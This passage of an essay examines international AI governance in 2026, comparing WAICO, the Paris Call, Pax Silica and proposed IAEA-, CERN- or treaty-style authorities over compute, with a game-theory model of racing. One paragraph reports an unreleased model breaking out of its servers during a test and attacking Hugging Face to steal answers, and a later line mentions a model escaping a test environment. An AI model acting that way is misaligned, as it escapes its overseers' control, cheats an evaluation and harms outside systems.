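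Kazakhstan published a draft of the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization for public comment. According to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, the draft limits cooperation to civilian purposes. Members would work together on governance, standardisation and safe development, and exchange good practice. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software.

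None of these accounts mentions inspections, penalties or a power to issue binding rules. Kazakhstan's ministry also expected membership to have no negative legal consequences for the country. The ministry had a reason to be reassuring because it was promoting the treaty, but its statement is consistent with an organisation that requires little of its members.

The accounts also leave out the voting rules and the budget, which may matter more than the stated aims. If each member has one vote and all contribute funding, Tanzania could help write a standard that Chinese companies then follow. If China pays for most of the staff and research, the standards may simply describe what Chinese models already do. Smaller members could still benefit, because a common format would let a ministry replace one open-weight model with another. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the format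 might mainly help Chinese developers find users.

WAICO is not yet fully operational. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China the first founding member to do so (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026). China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South.

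In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, James Görgen (2026), an adviser in Brazil's development ministry, contrasts WAICO with the American approach. He writes that the United States governs AI through executive power and companies' proposals, "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". The June order and the September accord support his description. But WAICO's treaty does not yet give Brazilians any more control over Chinese models than over American ones. Görgen also works for one of WAICO's founding governments.

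### Paris and Bridgetown

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

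Normally, only states and organisations of states sign treaties. The Paris Call includes companies as signatories alongside governments, which makes sense because the companies hold the models and would have to report the incidents. But it is voluntary, sets no date, and lets each signatory decide when testing is appropriate. Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, have made a more precise promise to the White House, also voluntary, to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

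Two weeks later, Barbados hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted the framework to include all countries. A secretary-general cannot make any state negotiate. The Council of Europe's convention took about two years to draft, and the governments involved agreed on more than the United States and China do.

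Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly provide regional pools of GPUs so that every country has a basic amount of computing power. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has little reason to build its own large cluster, but a Caribbean pool could let its universities and hospitals run open-weight models without renting from a foreign cloud company.

Someone would have to choose the site, operate the machines and decide whose work runs first. The host state would have territorial authority over the building, and the chips would almost certainly come from American or Chinese companies. The summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but does not oblige them to do so.

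### Compute, the United States and China

Most of the bodies in the table do not deal with compute directly. The UN panel can study it and the Global Dialogue can discuss it. The Council of Europe's convention covers how AI affects people's rights, regardless of the hardware used. WAICO's listed functions include standards and software but not allocating chips. The AI Act uses compute to decide which models need closer supervision, but does not limit how many accelerators a company may own.

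The arrangements that do concern hardware are voluntary or vague. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, wants its members to connect their AI infrastructure, according to a text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The United States leads Pax Silica, which it launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals under a framework that TechCentral describes as non-binding. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a related US statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which covers data centres, energy, chips and wider access to compute, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

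Of the bodies in the table, only the Global Dialogue brings the American and Chinese governments together. This limits what the others could achieve even with stronger powers, because over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If WAICO's members agreed to let inspectors into all their data centres, the inspectors still couldn't examine most of the world's accelerators. The Commission gets around this by controlling access to a rich market, which Kenya or Barbados cannot do alone.

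### Two clubs that want the same members

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's AI minister, signed his country up to Pax Silica in Washington on 25 June 2026 (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026). At the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 was still switched off worldwide because of the US order. Three weeks later, Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Anastasia Kim's *Kazakhstan joins the global AI elite as Zhaslan Madiyev enters UN-backed Commission* reports that he has also joined an AI commission set up by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

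Joining every international AI body is a sensible policy for Kazakhstan. It has critical minerals that the United States wants, it would like American chips, and China offers cheap models and training. As long as none of these bodies imposes serious duties, each new membership commits the country to little.

The US government has considered making countries choose between the AI coalition it leads and China's. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters saw in August, would tell the 35 signatories of the June statement that they cannot join both, according to AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The draft, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post, reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It does not name China, but it rules out "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish when the department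 planned to send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of in both WAICO and Pax Silica. Qatar may be another, since it signed the Pax Silica declaration in January and kt.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists it among WAICO's founders. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the WAICO agreement, apparently without complaint from either side.

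Such overlaps could be the beginning of common rules. A state that belongs to two groups has a reason to keep their demands from conflicting, and its officials can carry ideas between them. Guterres, who attended the signing in Shanghai, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. He evidently did not see it as a rival to the UN's work.

The draft letter is better evidence of division, because it would punish overlapping membership. A supply coalition meant to keep chips, models and minerals away from a competitor may lose value when a member also joins another group, whereas human rights rules do not. Washington's position is also harder for other governments to accept after June. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts think improvised decisions about access to advanced models are hurting American efforts to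 export AI, just as Chinese models become cheaper and more capable. A government that has recently lost access to a model overnight will want a second supplier, which the letter would ask it to give up.

Shared membership is a weak sign of agreement when the groups require so little of their members. Accepting the same test results would be a stronger one. Guterres's common methods for evaluating models would let the Commission, WAICO's members and the Paris Call's signatories measure, for example, how much a model helps with a cyberattack, and compare their findings even if they set different limits. States could start on this without giving any organisation power over their data centres, although developers would have to let someone test their models.

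## The case for and against supranational authority over AI compute

States can compare safety tests without giving anyone power over their data centres, but some governments want an institution that could do more. In September 2026, leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of Finland. It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI models pass certain levels of capability. Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed it, but according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the United States, China, Japan and India did not.

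The Call does not say whether the institution would be intergovernmental or could overrule a state, for instance by ordering it to close a data centre. More detailed plans usually follow the model of a nuclear inspectorate, a shared physics laboratory or an arms control treaty.

### An inspectorate like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most common comparison. Five days before the Call, a candidate for UN secretary-general said the world should regulate AI much as it does nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The Call echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body, according to Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has co-written a plan for an international organisation to govern the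 most advanced AI. These companies know the risks well, but they could gain from rules that are expensive for smaller competitors to follow.

An AI inspectorate would have to know where the large data centres are, enter them, check what the chips are doing and get someone to act on violations. The IAEA has some of these powers over some states. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Many have also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites at short notice. But the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

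The IAEA also cannot punish anyone. Its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the same five powers have vetoes. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency with the IAEA's powers could inspect a data centre in Kenya, but the US government would decide which American ones it could inspect.

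In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, and no country could veto its penalties. The Soviet Union refused. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) describes President Eisenhower's less ambitious offer of 1953, which would give states nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use if they promised not to seek the bomb. A similar deal for AI would give countries accelerators in exchange for inspections. The UAE's chip agreement with Washington is a loose precedent.

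Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, doubts that nuclear energy is a close analogy for AI. Nuclear energy involves a small set of techniques and specific materials, whereas people can use AI for almost anything. He is right about AI as a whole, but accelerators resemble uranium more than models do. A handful of companies make the best ones, and anyone who wants to train a large model needs thousands of them. Model weights are harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

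### A joint laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for plans in which states would pool money, chips and researchers to build advanced AI together. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, compared a plan for very large AI data centres in Europe to CERN.

A joint AI laboratory would need money, a site and staff to build models. To end a race between states, it would also need the power to make its members give up competing projects and to stop outsiders from starting new ones. CERN never had either power. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council and pays according to its national income. CERN could not stop the United States from building rival particle colliders, and American physicists competed with it for decades. Members can also leave, as Spain did in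 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

CERN's openness would also be hard to copy. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results and rules out military work. Its members give up little by accepting these terms, because nobody can sell a newly discovered particle. But a model that could find flaws in every country's encryption would be both valuable and dangerous. An international AI laboratory could not simply publish the weights of such a model, and its members would have to agree on who could use them.

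CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. A European laboratory could still make good models available to public researchers. But if the American and Chinese companies carried on as before, the laboratory would become another competitor.

### A treaty limiting large training runs

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. The institute wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to do it safely. The researchers fear that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction.

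Their treaty would measure a training run by the number of calculations it takes:

- States would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
- States would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

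People could go on using existing models. A council initially made up of the United States and China would run the treaty, and other states would join over time. Members would pressure holdouts with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

These limits are strict. If each chip averages 40 per cent of its top speed, a cluster of 1,024 H100s would reach the monitored level in about seven hours and the banned level in four weeks. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about four times the banned level of compute to train, so the limits would prohibit training a similar model in the same way.

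Other proposals set very different limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of licences, export controls and hardware restrictions that could stop training runs above 10²⁵ calculations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two other proposals whose bans would start at 10²⁷. The 1,024-chip cluster could run for 77 years without exceeding that limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

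The closest historical model is arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. No organisation had authority over them, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. But both governments owned their missiles, whereas an AI treaty would restrict the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies.

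### Why states might accept a higher authority

The simplest argument for supranational authority is that AI can do harm outside the country that regulates it. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers during a test and attacked the platform Hugging Face to steal the answers. American authorities could deal with that case because both companies operate in the United States. If a model attacked a Nairobi bank, Kenya could investigate the damage but would have no right to inspect the developer's safeguards.

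Cross-border harm is a reason for states to cooperate, but to justify a body that can overrule them, advocates also have to show that governments would break or avoid a voluntary agreement. They usually point to the race between developers and between states. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for international cooperation on safety. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. Altman denied that they were trapped in a race and said OpenAI had slowed down voluntarily before. The new models may have been safe, so their release does not prove him wrong, but it does show how little outsiders can learn from a company's promise to be careful.

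The third argument is about who decides. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and should involve governments that answer to their people. Kenyans can elect a government, but it has little influence over these companies. Chesterman cites a UN report which found that the G7 members were party to all of the leading international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries were party to none. He thinks ordinary users have an interest in limiting AI companies but no leverage over them.

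A supranational body would help with this only if people outside the powerful states had a real say. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose might protect Kenyans from a dangerous model, but its council would start with two member countries, and about four fifths of the world's people live outside them.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows what a higher authority could add. Suppose two rival states each choose between restraint, which means limiting large training runs, and racing. If both show restraint, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are illustrative, and the table gives one state's result:

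| This state's choice | If the rival shows restraint | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 |
| Racing, with a 60% chance of a fine of 2 | 2.8 | −0.2 |

Without a fine, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

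Suppose an inspectorate detects racing with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*, which could be a trade sanction or a loss of chips. This reduces the payoff from racing by an average of *pF*. If the rival shows restraint, racing yields 4 − *pF* and restraint yields 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 − *pF* and restraint yields 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice in both cases when *pF* exceeds 1. With a fine of 2, the inspectorate has to catch more than half of all violations. With a fine of 10, catching more than a tenth would be enough, but with a fine of 0.5, even perfect detection would not deter racing.

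False accusations make the task harder. If inspectors wrongly fine a restrained state with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. With a fine of 2 and a 10 per cent chance of a false accusation, *p* must exceed 0.6.

Nobody can measure *p* directly, because a violation that inspectors miss leaves no record. Inspectors could test how many known data centres their methods would have found, but a government hiding one would take more care to conceal it. The United States and China would probably trust their own intelligence agencies more than an international body. Scher and colleagues accept this and would support each country's efforts to check the other independently.

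It is even harder to say who would impose *F* on a great power. The Security Council could not, since either country would veto the penalty. A group of smaller states could refuse to sell it equipment, but at a high cost to themselves. The most credible punishment would come from the rival, which could start racing again. If both had been showing restraint, the violator's payoff in the next round would then fall from 3 to 1. If that round matters as much as the current one, this has the same effect as a fine of 2, and no supranational body is necessary. The threat fails if one round of racing would give the violator a permanent lead, because the rival could no longer punish it. It also gives a state no reason to show restraint while its rival is already racing.

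The game assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which may be false. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and said it was leading China "by a lot". If his government expects to win and values mutual racing at 3.5, it would be better off without the agreement. It would then see a body with the power to fine it as a threat, and would not join.

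### What inspectors can learn from compute

Verification works best on large sites. Satellite images, electricity records and building permits can reveal a big data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, think outsiders can find most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s or more, as long as nobody tries to hide them. A facility at that threshold draws about 10 MW, a tenth of what the data centre imagined near Nairobi would use. The smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public information, so intelligence agencies may do better. However, inspectors could not completely rule out that a state had hidden a facility several times larger than the threshold.

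Public records of AI chips have large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of data centres shows the location of only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, so a more thorough search would locate more chips.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make the processors, the memory and the lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could register each accelerator and check that it arrived at a monitored data centre. They would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. They would not find chips hidden before the agreement began.

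Once a chip is in a monitored data centre, inspectors can estimate how hard it is working and whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. They can also repeat part of a declared training run to see whether the result matches. Scher and colleagues admit that these checks could expose sensitive information, so governments would have to trust the inspectors or develop methods that reveal less.

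The size of a training run does not determine whether a model is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call limits on large training runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. They expect much of the danger to come from further training of existing models or from the way people run them. Two training runs of the same size could produce a weather model and a model that finds software flaws, so someone has to examine the data or test the finished model to tell them apart.

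A fixed compute limit also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 accelerators to train today, and better methods halve the required compute every year. After five years, about 310 accelerators could train it in the same time, and fewer if the chips had improved. The authority would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring universities and small companies under rules written for a few very large companies. If it kept the limit unchanged, dangerous training runs would become legal.

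The 1,024-GPU cluster that Syed and colleagues modelled for Kenya draws only 2.35 MW, well below the size that outsiders can reliably detect. Yet 1,024 H100s could reach the level banned by Scher and colleagues' treaty within a month, so the treaty could not be enforced by satellite without a nearly complete register of chips. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into more efficient training. That restriction would be far more intrusive than counting chips, since it could make an ordinary computer science paper illegal and inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

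### Objections and replies

Many critics start with enforcement. An authority that could not make the United States obey would have no power over most of the world's AI compute. The UN is a discouraging precedent. Its Charter commits member states to agree to make armed forces available to the Security Council, but Chesterman notes that they have not concluded any such agreement since 1945. Supporters can reply that great powers accept limits when a rival accepts equal ones, as the missile treaty showed. That is a good reason to think an agreement is possible, but it favours a treaty between the powers more than an institution above them.

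A body that could enforce its decisions would create the opposite danger. A Kenyan ministry that Washington cuts off from Claude can still run a Chinese open-weight model, but it would have no alternative if one authority controlled every large cluster. A government could also use a pause button to disable its opponents' computers. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the current race creates more.

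Designers could reduce this danger by allowing members to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice, but North Korea's withdrawal shows that an easy exit helps states that plan to cheat as well as those that fear abuse. A narrow remit is probably the better safeguard. An authority that could stop very large training runs but had no power over inference could not switch off a hospital's existing model.

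Democratic control is another weak point, as it was for the expert agencies that Blake and Gilman propose. Supporters answer that Kenyans have even less control over Anthropic or the US Commerce Department, which is a good reply if the new body gives Kenyans a voice. The IAEA's board has 35 member states, 22 of them elected by the wider membership, so great powers need not run inspections alone. A similar AI board could include Kenya, but a larger board would find it harder to agree.

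A supranational authority might also be too slow. The IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, while AI developers release new models every few months. A treaty that fixed its limits in the text could be out of date before enough states ratified it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer addresses this problem by allowing a two-thirds majority, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The change binds even those who voted against it, though in practice the members have always reached consensus. States might accept the same procedure for AI if it applied only to a technical limit on training, although they would be giving a majority power over a far more valuable industry.

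Schmitt's suspicion of anyone who claims to act for humanity also applies here. In the years before the Second World War, many proposals for an international air force relied on one country's planes, usually the proposer's own, flying under an international flag. An AI authority whose inspectors, chips and testing methods were mostly American could work the same way. Wakefield, a geographer at Florida Atlantic University, makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that AI safety experts have adopted a habit from climate politics, in which an authority announces a catastrophe and then justifies its own power by holding it back.

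Her argument is a reason to ask who benefits from a warning, but it does not show that the warning is false. She accepts that some of the risks are real, and describes the Hugging Face attack herself. With no international body in place, the United States already makes decisions for foreign users on its own, without having to give them a reason. Two rivals who inspected each other would at least have an interest in exposing each other's exaggerations, though they might also find it convenient to agree on rules that kept everyone else behind.

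Wakefield also worries that control would stop people from experimenting. She thinks new forms of art and technology come from direct contact with a new medium, and complains that Fable's safeguards interrupted users mid-project. She mostly has American inventors in mind, but Hui's case for technodiversity raises a similar concern for other places. New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025), which considers AI sovereignty from the perspective of the Global South, also finds no template that suits every country perfectly. It favors independence in a few critical areas and regional coalitions that build bargaining power.

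How much variety a compute limit would destroy depends on where states set it. Suppose Kenyan engineers retrain an open-weight model to recognise crop pests, using eight H100s for a week. At 40 per cent of top speed, this takes about 2 × 10²¹ calculations, a fifth of the level at which even Scher and colleagues would require monitoring, so the engineers could carry on without asking anyone. They would lose more if they discovered a way to train models with much less compute, because the treaty's research rules might forbid them to publish it or develop it further. A rule against very large runs would do much less harm to local experiments than a rule against research.

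### Designs that need less power

Governments could get some of the benefits without creating a higher authority, for example by recognising one another's safety tests. Civil aviation has worked this way since the Chicago Convention of 1944. Countries accept a foreign airworthiness certificate if the country that issued it meets agreed minimum standards, so Kenya does not have to test every aircraft that lands in Nairobi. The convention dates from the same period as the failed plans for an international air force, and it has lasted because it requires much less of states.

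The Paris Call contains some elements of an AI equivalent. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Kenya could use these results without building its own testing institute. It could still reject a model that another country considered safe, because recognising a test would not oblige it to accept the model.

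Unlike an aircraft, however, a hosted model can change overnight, so a certificate would have to apply to a particular version with particular safeguards, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after major updates. Countries would also need to trust the testers. Few governments would rely on a laboratory that had never been allowed to examine a model without its filters.

Shared incident reporting would be easier to start. The September Call asks for it, and Altman told the Security Council that reports should be "accurate and speedy" and go through secure channels between companies and governments. If one company reported that its model had escaped from a test environment, others could check whether theirs can do the same. Some reports would have to stay confidential at first, which would favour the states that received them early, as with the cryptographic weaknesses in December.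 A deadline for telling everyone would limit that advantage.

Reporting and common tests would help governments spot dangerous behaviour but include no penalty, so in the game they raise *p* and leave *F* at zero. They are most useful when a company or government wants to be careful but lacks information, and they cannot restrain one that has decided to race.

That would take a narrower treaty among the few states that host most of the compute. The United States and China together have more than 80 per cent of it, so an agreement between them would cover most large training runs. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could help verify it because they make chips, memory or manufacturing equipment. The first version could require each government to tell the other about very large runs and let the other check the declared sites. A ban could come later if the checks worked.

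Such a treaty would avoid some of the problems of a world authority. Each power could leave if the other cheated, and neither would have to obey an institution it did not control. The United Kingdom could host negotiations, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during its coming presidency of the G20, which includes both powers. But Trump's speech in September suggests that Washington sees little reason to negotiate, and smaller states have few ways to persuade it.

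Kenya would gain from a safer AI race but would have no vote on its rules. It could ask for something in return for accepting them, as non-nuclear states did when they renounced nuclear weapons. The great powers would lose little by sharing test results and early incident reports. A guaranteed supply of compute would be worth more to Kenya, but it would require Washington to give up the power it used in June.
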